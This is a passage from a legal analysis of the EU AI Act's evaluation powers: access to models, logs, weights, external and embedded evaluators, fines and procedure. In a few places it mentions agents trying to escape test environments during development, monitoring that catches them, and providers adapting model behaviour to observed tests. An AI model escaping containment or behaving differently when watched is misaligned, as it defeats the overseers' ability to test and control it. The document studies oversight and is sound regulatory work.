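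The Commission may set minimum technical requirements in its access decision, including for performance, latency and throughput. It should do this whenever it plans to test agents, and should calculate the figures from the planned test beforehand. For a company that serves millions of users, 5,000 tokens a second would be a very small load.

Article 2(2) also requires the provider to ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The most obvious example is automatic misuse detection, which may block a tester's account because someone who asks hundreds of questions about pathogens or software flaws looks like a malicious user. "Other" constraints could include terms of service that forbid probing the safeguards, or a provider's rule that one of its employees must sit in on every session. The word "materially" allows ordinary security measures,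 such as two-step login.

The provider must give access both within the decision's time limit and "without undue delay". A provider that could open an account in a day should not take three weeks just because the decision allows it. The regulation sets no minimum or maximum length for the time limit.

The time limit determines when access must begin, but Article 2 does not regulate how long it lasts. Uuk had asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, longer periods for models with systemic risk or when the experts need them, and an express power to extend. The final text includes none of this. The Commission can probably set a period as one of the "conditions" in its decision. Under Article 14(4), it also defines the "duration" of any real-time sharing of information through an API.

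The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Developers often allow less, and Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think evaluators can usually find only obvious problems in one to three weeks, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The Commission is better placed than those evaluators because it does not have to fit its work around a release date. It could set 20 business days as a starting point and end access when specified tests are complete.

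The length of access is also limited, because permanent access "just in case" would be hard to justify as appropriate to the objectives of a particular evaluation. Developers update their models often, so during a long evaluation the expert may end up testing a different model from the one they started with, unless the decision names a version and requires the provider to keep it available.

### Turning off the logs

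Providers normally record who uses their systems, when, and often what they ask. Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary to ensure the ...".

Logs would show the provider the questions in the Commission's private tests and what the Commission suspects. Uuk supported this power because a provider watching the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

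Industry strongly opposed turning off logs. CCIA Europe (2026) argued that it conflicts with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, and possibly with duties under data protection, cybersecurity and financial rules. BSA added that without logs a provider could not check whether evaluators had used its source code or weights only for the stated purpose. BSA proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides.

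The more troubling objection came from the Actuarial Association of Europe, which generally supported the regulation. Its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) pointed out that inspectors usually want an audit trail. Without one, the Commission may find it harder to show what its evaluators did, and so to defend a measure against the provider.

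The two sides are partly talking about different records. The evaluation is threatened by a content log, which records prompts and answers. Protecting the model mostly takes a connection log, which records which account connected, from where, and how much data left the servers. The words "to the extent necessary" support a decision to turn off the content log and keep the connection log, and it is hard to think of an evaluation that would need more. The Commission would then have to keep its own full record, which would settle any later claim by a provider that an expert had coaxed the model into a dangerous answer.

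Some logs also serve as safety monitoring, because companies watch their agents partly to catch any that try to leave their test environment. An expert who runs an agent with both its safeguards and the provider's monitoring turned off would need the Commission to provide equivalent containment and monitoring before starting.

The Commission also cannot easily confirm that a provider has complied. When an expert uses an API, every prompt passes through the provider's servers, so for its most sensitive tests the Commission may need to run the model in an environment the provider cannot observe.

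### Versions without safety training

Evaluators want to test both what the finished product will do and what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. The second test usually requires a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Uuk asked the Commission to state that its powers cover versions from both before and after safety measures are applied, but Article 2 does not mention these versions.

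The Commission can still make a good case for access to a helpful-only version. The list is open-ended, and employee-level access includes such a version if the provider's own researchers use one. Under Article 2(4), the provider must also give access to all elements of the model needed for the evaluation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a version without safety training that comes from the same pre-training run is part of the model concerned.

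A provider's best answer to a request for a version without refusals would be that none exists. Article 92(3) is a power to request access to a model, and reading it as a duty to build a new one would be a stretch. An expert with fine-tuning access can still try to remove the refusals without the provider's help.

Filters outside the model are simpler to deal with than trained refusals, because the provider can switch them off for one account. A filter that blocks every question about pathogens is arguably the sort of technical constraint that Article 2(2) bans from an evaluation of biological risk. Trained refusals are harder to describe as a constraint on access, because they are part of how the model behaves.

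### Where experts would examine the weights

The regulation allows access to the weights but does not specify whether they would leave the provider's premises. This matters more for weights than for anything else on the list, because anyone who copies them has the model and can fine-tune it or remove its safeguards.

BSA asked the Commission to delete all references to third-party access to weights. It cited a 2024 RAND report that listed 38 ways to attack model weights, and warned that if the EU could demand weights, this would encourage countries with weaker security or hostile interests to do the same. In its view, the Commission could learn everything it needed through controlled API access, joint testing, or secure environments that leave the weights in the developer's custody.

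This argument bears more on where experts work than on how much access they get. Inside a secure environment, an expert can run white-box tests on the weights without being able to copy them. Charnock and colleagues suggest the same approach, either through an API that exposes internal values or on the developer's premises. They also describe secure enclaves, protected hardware that hides each party's data from the other. Enclaves still need all parties online at once, and some privacy tools remain inefficient for very large computations.

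Article 78 and practical constraints both favour leaving the weights where they are. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and running dozens of agents on it requires specialised servers that a university group is unlikely to own.

The drawback is that the provider then controls the machines, so it could slow them down or watch what the expert does. For most evaluations, the ban on material constraints and the power over logs should be enough to deal with this. Moving the weights would make sense mainly if the Commission had reason to believe the provider was interfering, and they should then go to a system the Commission controls, not to an expert's laboratory.

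CCIA Europe also noted the risk that one expert may evaluate several competing providers. The final regulation does not prevent this. An expert who learns how one company solved a problem cannot easily forget it when advising on a rival's model, even if they don't intend to leak anything.

### From the March draft to the July text

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the main provisions on access, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises them. The final text kept every item on the draft's list but changed the conditions attached to them.

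| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the purpose | No express test, according to BSA | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Employee-level access | On the list | On the list, and expressly not a ceiling |
| Speed | Not mentioned by PPC Land or Digital Watch | Commission may set minimum requirements |
| Constraints on testing | Not mentioned by PPC Land or Digital Watch | Banned if they materially impede an appropriate evaluation |
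| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to disable it |
| Provider's deadline | Timely and effective access | No undue delay, and within a set time limit |
| Real-time data through APIs | Commission defines the methods | Commission may first invite the provider to propose others |

Providers gained the link to the evaluation's purpose and a chance to suggest safer ways of sending data. Dropping the word "remove" also helps them, because a company can switch a log back on after an evaluation much more easily than it can rebuild one. But the Commission rejected their proposals to delete the references to weights, source code and employee-level access, and to require a structured dialogue before any request.

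The wording on system state also improved. The draft referred to access to "inspect and modify system state interaction with the model", which barely makes sense. BSA feared that "modify" would let experts alter the behaviour of a live model, and wanted them only to inspect. The final version allows changes "during interaction with the model", which suggests a test session. An access decision could remove any remaining doubt about live models by specifying that experts work on a separate copy.

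According to PPC Land, the Dutch business association AI & Partners objected that employee-level access sets an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". A company that lets hundreds of engineers use its unreleased models exposes more to the Commission than one that restricts them to ten people. The final text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The evaluation's objectives now determine what the Commission can ask for, and employees' access is only an example.

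### Does Article 2 go further than the Act?

The Proceedings Regulation is an implementing act, which ranks below the AI Act and may add detail to it but not extend it. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about the EU's job-search network, the Court of Justice held that implementing rules must respect a law's general aims and be necessary or appropriate for carrying it out, without supplementing or amending it even in minor respects. A provider that challenges an access decision in court can also argue that Article 2 itself is invalid, so the first contested evaluation may lead a court to review the whole list.

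CCIA Europe argued that the draft broke this rule. It read Article 92(3) as saying that the Commission should go beyond an API to "further" means only if it has to. It described employee-level access as far beyond the standards in similar EU laws, and wanted any access to a model to be a last resort. BSA stressed that the Act grants access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", not to a third party's servers, and that Article 92 does not mention logs.

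The Act's wording counts against an order of preference among the means of access. Article 92(3) joins APIs and further means, including source code, with "or", and sets no condition for moving from one to the other. For high-risk AI systems, by contrast, Article 74(13) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows market surveillance authorities to see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if testing based on the provider's data and documentation has failed to settle the matter. Article 92(6) also instructs the Commission to set out "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations", and BSA itself called the Act's wording "deliberately open-ended", though tied to the purpose of evaluating the model. Uuk welcomed the list partly because it would reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Act allows.

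The legal basis for access is stronger for some items on the list than for others. It is probably strongest for the weights, because they are the model in the most literal sense, and a law that expressly covers source code can hardly exclude them. Inspecting and changing a model's internal values is an ordinary way to test it, so this fits "technical means and tools" well enough if the expert works on a separate copy.

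Access to infrastructure is more doubtful, because Article 92(3) covers only access to the model, and servers are not part of the model. The Commission's best argument for access is that Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure", and that the Commission can hardly check this without seeing the infrastructure. That argument does not cover other general-purpose models, whose providers have no such duty.

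The power over logs is the easiest to challenge because it involves ordering the provider to change its own systems rather than to give access. The Commission would have to defend such an order as one of the "conditions for the evaluations", which would be much easier if the order covered only the content of its tests than if it switched off all logging.

A court could avoid ruling on most of this. Access only "may include" the items on the list and must always suit the evaluation's objectives, so judges can uphold Article 2 and still annul a decision that requires too much access. A provider therefore has a better chance of winning by challenging the reasons for a particular request than by challenging the list. For example, it could argue that an evaluation didn't need the model's weights because API access would have been enough.

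## Evaluators hired by the model's own provider

Outside evaluators have so far obtained special access to advanced models by agreement with the developers. The Act does not require providers to invite them. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, and Recital 114 mentions independent external testing only as one option. The Code of Practice contains a firmer commitment to external evaluation.

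The Decoder reported that the first draft of the Code had signatories arrange expert testing before release "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". In the final text, third parties do the testing and the Commission's AI Office reads the results.

### When the Code calls for outsiders

The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to a full risk assessment at least before they release a model, and again when something seriously undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. The assessment must always cover CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each risk, qualified independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the provider's own staff, with two exceptions.

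One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the provider must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. Any model on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if no outsider has tested it, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code treats providers as knowing enough about their own models, but they need the weights of anyone else's. OpenAI can therefore compare a small new model with its own o3, but a newcomer without older models would need the weights of another provider's model.

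The other exception applies if the provider searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so some genuine searches will fail. But the provider decides whether applicants are qualified, which makes the exception easier to use than it should be.

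### Access, time and independence

The chapter entitles external evaluators to the same kinds of access and resources as the provider's internal testers. These include, "as appropriate", the model's internal numerical values, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message), relevant training data, earlier test results, and enough computing power and engineering help to repeat failed runs. The Code allows at least 20 business days for most tests, so a provider that first holds a 20-day public call should open it at least eight weeks before release.

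The Code is more explicit than the Proceedings Regulation about helpful-only versions. Its weakness is the phrase "as appropriate", because the provider first judges what is appropriate and can cite security as a reason to give evaluators less access.

OpenAI reports that it arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 on subjects including long-running autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. The outside teams used their own methods, but OpenAI coordinated the work.

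Under the Code's definition, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. Accepting a fee from the signatory does not necessarily make an evaluator dependent. A laboratory could afford to lose a provider that supplies 5% of its income but not one that supplies 60%, and the Code does not set a threshold between those shares.

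The definition also covers only ties to the signatory and its subsidiaries or associates, so an evaluator that depends on fees from the signatory's main competitor would still meet it. By contrast, the Commission must consider contracts with any provider when it appoints its own experts.

The signatory must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office "based on the qualification criteria". Those criteria cover expertise, information security and a promise to protect confidential information. Independence appears only in the glossary, so a signatory could give the required explanation without saying how much it pays the evaluator, and the AI Office would have to request that information.

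### Testing after release

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. The access requirement is the Code's most useful provision for university researchers, who may have no contract with a provider and little chance of getting one.

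Signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators in retaliation for testing a model or publishing findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The protection against retaliation is written for testing after release, so an evaluator working before release should have it included in the contract.

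### What the AI Office receives

Each signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The report must include the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, any available reports from external evaluators, and a description of the access those evaluators had (Samwald et al.). If no external evaluators took part, the provider must justify their absence.

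The report is due by the time the model reaches the market, but a provider acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days later if it first submits an interim version. In the interim version, the provider must state whether external evaluators influenced the decision to release, but it need not include their reports. The AI Office might therefore not read an evaluator's warning until three weeks after the public has started using the model.

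### Who signed, and what applies to the others

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI among the signatories of the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk. The people who chaired the drafting say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the duties for such models would apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

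Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies, and the Commission's later list does not include Alibaba or DeepSeek either.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still meet Article 55, but they don't get the legal certainty that signatories do, and they have made no promise about external evaluators. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's requests of August 2026 nevertheless showed that it expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. Some Chinese companies also received requests, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

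A non-signatory could argue that strong internal testing is enough, and Article 55 does not clearly rule that out. A frontier company would struggle to win that argument, because most of its competitors have accepted that outsiders should check their work. Meta itself let METR assess its internal agents in early 2026.

### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The AI Office has begun to specify what the Code leaves open about evaluators. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report on 21 October, describes the response as positive, with some concerns. Participants asked for clarifications and commented on how to score financial and management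 independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change.

A score would help most with the Code's two weak points, the undefined limit on financial dependence and the provider's freedom to call every applicant unqualified. It would also let the AI Office compare a provider's choice with the alternatives.

The AI Office selected participants largely for their experience in testing models, so some of the organisations that commented on the scoring system will probably be scored under it. This overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field, but it is a good reason to publish the whole system, though the Commission has so far spoken of developing and communicating "(parts of)" one.

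### What "embedded" means

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models through an external interface. An embedded evaluator is also external to the company, but works inside it for an extended period, with access like an employee's to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. The idea gained momentum in September 2026, when leading companies committed to it, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). European Commission staff will discuss the approach with experts at an online workshop in January 2027.

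The argument for embedding is that some risks arise long before release. An agent can escape during training or testing, and whether anyone notices depends on the company's monitoring. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the incident's timing supports it.

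GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them and the models' alignment. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets stricter terms than the Code. Under these terms, evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, and companies should be able to redact reports only briefly and for a few specific reasons.

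OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo, will have six people inside the company for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo is allowed to explain the limits of its work publicly, so readers will at least be able to judge how far to trust a reassuring result. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

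*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether the evaluators are independent enough. It cites people who move between the Forum's twelve member organisations and the industry, and the funding that many of those organisations get from the effective altruism movement, which finances much AI safety work. Money from a charity does not make an evaluator dependent on OpenAI, so it would not breach the Code's definition unless the charity were itself tied to the company. But evaluators with the same funders may also share assumptions about which risks matter, and hiring several of them would not correct for that.

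Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the scientific panel that advises the Commission, is also Apollo's chief executive. The Commission would be sensible to keep him out of the panel's work on OpenAI while Apollo's pilot lasts.

The AI Office's questions for January cover most of these difficulties. It asks who should grade embedded evaluators, how to settle disputes about scope, when a company may redact a report, and whether individuals should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. If embedding becomes established, the AI Office could also argue that the Code already requires it, because signatories have committed to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. That would be a bold reading, since the chapter requires outside evaluators only for the full assessment.

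Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The Commission can already demand employee-level access for a particular evaluation, but a permanent team would probably need the company's consent or a change in the law.

### The two routes compared

| | External evaluator | Appointed expert |
|---|---|---|
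| Who chooses the evaluator | The provider | The Commission |
| Who pays | Usually the provider, or the evaluator's own funders | The Commission |
| Legal basis of access | An agreement, which the Code supports if the provider has signed | Article 92 and an access decision |
| Depth of access | "Adequate" access, which can include internal values and versions with few safeguards | Whatever suits the evaluation's objectives, up to weights, source code and servers |
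| Confidentiality | By contract | By law |
| Who receives the findings | The provider, and the AI Office through the Model Report; the evaluator may be able to publish | The Commission; the expert has no right to publish |
| If the provider refuses | The evaluator can withdraw; a signatory must justify having no evaluator | The Commission can impose a fine |

Evaluators hired by a provider can test each major new model before release, when it is unclear whether the Commission has the power to do so, and the AI Office does not have to establish a legal ground first. They may also learn why the company made its choices. Martino Lena argues that safety depends on decisions such as when to stop testing, which providers do not have to disclose as decisions. An expert appointed by the Commission can repeat a test months later, but would find it much harder to reconstruct the discussion that led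 the company to stop.

Appointed experts can investigate questions a provider would rather not examine. They can run the same private test on several companies' models, which gives a fairer comparison than results from evaluators who had different access. They can also check whether a provider gave its external evaluators a weaker version of the model or withheld a tool that would have raised the score.

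### Using results from one route in the other

The AI Office can use external evaluators' results as soon as it has the Model Report. A worrying result might justify an investigation of systemic risk, and one with little supporting detail might lead to a request for more information and then to a compliance evaluation. The AI Office should be more careful about closing a case based on a favourable result, because the provider chose the evaluator.

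The underlying records are harder to get. Requests for information under Article 91 go to the provider, but the Code bars providers that have signed it from storing or analysing an evaluator's prompts and answers without permission. The evaluator may therefore hold the only full set, and its contract with the provider restricts what it can hand over. Providers and evaluators could solve this by agreeing in advance that the AI Office may see all the records. The Code already allows evaluators to describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office.

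The Commission can also share results with a provider, though less freely, because it has to protect its private tests and the investigation. The Code requires signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel when they identify risks. A short warning that a model has capabilities beyond those described in its Model Report could therefore oblige a signatory to reassess the model, even if the Commission never released the test.

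A Commission evaluation does not excuse a signatory from finding its own external evaluators, because neither exception in the Code covers it. The Commission also weighs evaluators' recent contracts with any provider, so an organisation that works for one provider may find it harder to test any company's model for the Commission the following year.

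## What follows from an evaluation, or from refusing one

An expert's report does not by itself oblige a provider to change anything. The Commission must first act on the report, by requesting measures under Article 93 of the Act or imposing a fine under Article 101. It can also use both articles against a provider that refused to give the experts access to its model.

### The measures the Commission can request

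The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure, and the Commission may request any of them only where "necessary and appropriate".

| Measure | Further condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None | Writing a missing copyright policy, or appointing a representative in the EU |
| Mitigation of a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about the risk | Adding a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks |
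| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None | Taking an agent off the EU market |

The Commission therefore cannot request mitigation of a systemic risk without an evaluation, even if it has a qualified alert, an incident report or worrying test results from the provider. This matters because the power over compliance steps, in the first row, does not cover Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. If a provider assessed its systemic risks badly, the Commission could fine it for the breach but could not use that power to make it redo the assessment.

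Read literally, Article 93 would let the Commission recall a model it had never tested, but not ask the provider for a better filter on the same model. This is probably a drafting mistake. The principle of proportionality would make a recall very hard to defend without strong evidence, and an evaluation is the obvious way to get that evidence.

The word "request" is milder than the power, since a provider that ignores a requested measure can be fined.

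The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models, so their meaning for models has to be inferred by analogy. Withdrawal would stop further supply, and recall would also end use by existing customers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do both quickly. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its download page but cannot reach the copies people already have. A restriction might be narrower, and Cornelißen suggests that it could leave EU customers without particular versions or functions. Companies that build on the model would have no new duties but might lose the model their product depends on.

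Providers have a right to be heard before the authority acts against them, except in an emergency. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on policing products. The authority must state the exact grounds for its measure and give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

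Article 18 covers any "measure, decision or order", which includes a decision demanding access to a model. A provider could therefore argue that it is entitled to 10 working days' notice before an access decision too, although the Proceedings Regulation does not mention a hearing at that stage. The Commission might answer that the Act's specific rules on evaluations take priority. Allowing the 10 days would do the Commission little harm in most cases and would remove one ground for challenging the evaluation.

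### Commitments

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by offering remedies, without being found to have broken the law.

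Commitments let the provider avoid a public finding of infringement and help design the remedy, and they give the Commission a change within months without a court case. The risk is that the Commission accepts vague promises. A commitment to "strengthen monitoring" would be nearly impossible to enforce, but the Commission could easily check a commitment to keep a given model's success rate on a given test below 5%, as long as it could run the test again.

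It is unclear whether breaking a commitment is punishable in itself. Article 101 provides for fines when a provider fails to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, but commitments are offered by the provider. The Commission could avoid this uncertainty by also formally requesting the same measure. If it had already closed proceedings, it could reopen them under Article 6(2) of its Proceedings Regulation, which allows this after broken commitments, misleading information or a significant change in the model's systemic risks.

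### Interim measures

Under Article 5(3) of the same regulation, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. For example, it can stop a provider from making a model available. The Commission needs a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. Article 5(3) would therefore not apply to a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule.

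Uuk supported this power but argued that limiting it to the period before proceedings was arbitrary, because investigations of complex models take a long time. The Commission kept the limit. The limit matters less in practice because Article 93 lets the Commission restrict a model at any stage, and the emergency exception in Article 18 lets it do so before hearing the provider.

Uuk also wanted the text to confirm that interim measures can apply to models already on the market. The final version does not state this expressly, but it refers to preventing a model from being "made available", which should cover continued sales.

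The legal basis for interim measures may be a bigger problem. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 of the Act mentions them, and an implementing regulation cannot add to the Act. The Commission would have to argue that Article 5(3) of the regulation only describes an urgent use of its existing power to restrict a model. It would be safer to cite Article 93 as well in any interim decision.

### The fine

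The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose it on a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- breached the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignored a request for information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failed to carry out a requested measure;
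- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million | 3% |

For providers with annual worldwide turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is a fixed amount, so it is proportionally heavier for smaller companies. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made, including under the Code of Practice.

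Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all four grounds. Christoph also estimates that a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. That estimate uses the whole group's turnover, while Article 101 refers to the provider's. Fines under EU competition law are normally based on the group's turnover, and the Commission would presumably do the same here.

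### Does refusing access pay?

Suppose a company with a turnover of €30 billion expects an evaluation to show that its best model is dangerous. If it refuses access, it risks a fine of up to €900 million. If it cooperates, it might lose EU sales of the model for a year, which could cost more. If a fine were the only consequence, refusing could be cheaper.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows every day until the company complies. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover per day, which would be about €4.1 million a day for this company. Article 101 and the Proceedings Regulation both mention "periodic penalty payments", but as Uuk pointed out, neither sets out when the Commission may impose them or how high they may be. Uuk asked the Commission to specify both, but the final regulation did not. Imposing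 a daily penalty without those rules would be risky for the Commission. It could instead adopt a second access decision and fine a second refusal, but that is slow.

The Commission has other ways to put pressure on a provider that refuses. It can have its experts test the public version, which would probably count as an evaluation and so allow the Commission to request mitigation. It can also restrict the model, arguing that nobody outside the company has been able to check a risk for which there is already some evidence. A refusal alone would be weak support for a restriction, since it proves nothing about the model, but it would be much stronger support when combined with a bad result from the public version.

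### The provider's defence

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages excluding annexes of evidence. It can ask for more time, as it can with an access decision. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, and its regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. Three weeks is short for answering a technical evaluation that took months, so extensions will probably be common.

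Once it has the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. The provider itself receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can see the full file. They may not tell the provider what they have read, and the Commission can require them to read some documents on its premises. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the provider's defence.

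The industry group CCIA Europe (2026) found the draft's protection for secrets too weak. It wanted third-party access to the file limited to people who need to know, and more time for companies to object before the Commission releases information they regard as secret. It also disliked the Commission's wide discretion over redactions. Under the final text, a company has one week to object and, if the Commission overrules it, at least another week before disclosure. Uuk worried that if smaller companies building on a provider's model complained about it, the provider could retaliate by cutting off their access. The regulation does not expressly protect their identity, though they could ask the Commission to treat it as confidential.

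These rights belong only to a provider facing a fine. If the Commission restricts a model under Article 93 without proposing a fine, the regulation gives the provider no access to the file, although losing the EU market could harm it more than a fine would. The provider would have to rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right of access to their own file.

The right of access also excludes internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, the Advisory Forum and the scientific panel. A provider would normally not see the panel's draft opinions, or emails in which members argued about an alert. This lets members speak frankly. The regulation makes an exception for information "necessary to prove an infringement", but not for information that would help to disprove one. If a panel member had written that the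 evaluators' method was unsound, the Commission could withhold that from the provider. Doing so would be unwise, because in *Aalborg Portland v Commission* (2004), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that a company denied a document in its favour need only show that the document could have been useful to its defence.

### Would an expert's findings stand up?

The evaluation is the hardest thing for the provider to contest in its defence. The experts may have used private tests, and the Commission may have made the provider switch off the logs that would have recorded them. Without those logs, the provider has no record of its own of what the experts did to its model.

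If an expert reports that a model broke into a test network in 12 of 60 attempts, the small sample means the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. A provider that repeated the test and got 8 successes would therefore not have refuted the finding. It would have a stronger case if it showed a flaw in the method, such as an unrealistic weakness in the test network or partial break-ins counted as successes. How an evaluator scores doubtful runs can decide the result, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The provider needs the prompts, transcripts and scoring rules to raise such points.

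The provider's outside technical experts can normally read all of these if they are on the file. They have no express right to run the tests, and running them on the provider's servers could reveal the private questions to the provider. The Commission can choose the "technical means" of disclosure, so it could let the provider's experts repeat a sample of the tests in the environment its own experts used.

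A court is likely to require some disclosure to the provider of the tests used in an evaluation. In *Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019), the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a decision blocking a merger because the Commission had relied on an economic model without showing UPS its final version. UPS had to show only that it might have defended itself better, not that it would have won. The tests in an evaluation play much the same role as the economic model did in that case.

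The Commission would be sensible to base a case only on tests it is willing to show to the provider's outside experts, and to save the others for evaluating later models. Showing the tests still has a drawback, because specialists who work for AI companies will have read the questions, even though they are not allowed to use them for anything else. The Commission's record of the tests should include every failed attempt, because a single success that nobody can reproduce would be poor evidence.

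The provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts, where it could renew any objection to an expert's independence. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they can only review whether a measure under Article 93 is lawful. EU judges usually give the Commission some latitude on complex economic questions, but since *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) they have checked whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent. They would probably treat technical evidence about a model the same way.

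### Who learns the result

The Proceedings Regulation does not require the Commission to publish the result of an evaluation. It requires the Commission to tell the provider the result only if preliminary findings follow. The regulation lets the Commission ask companies to mark the secrets in its decisions, which suggests that the Commission expects to publish some decisions. But an evaluation that finds nothing wrong need not end in a decision.

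Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, asked the Commission to publish a summary at the end of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed. Without one, Uuk argued, civil society, journalists and the European Parliament could not meaningfully oversee enforcement. Uuk also wanted researchers, civil society groups and affected companies to be able to submit evidence during proceedings, as interested third parties can in competition cases. The final regulation includes neither proposal. It gives a right to comment only to a company that builds on the model and whose complaint led to the proceedings, and only before the Commission closes them.

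There are legitimate reasons for secrecy. A summary might reveal a provider's trade secrets, the questions in a private test or a method of getting round safeguards. Publishing an unfavourable result before the provider has replied could damage a company whose objections turn out to be right. And if the Commission published every result immediately, the provider could work out what the Commission was investigating.

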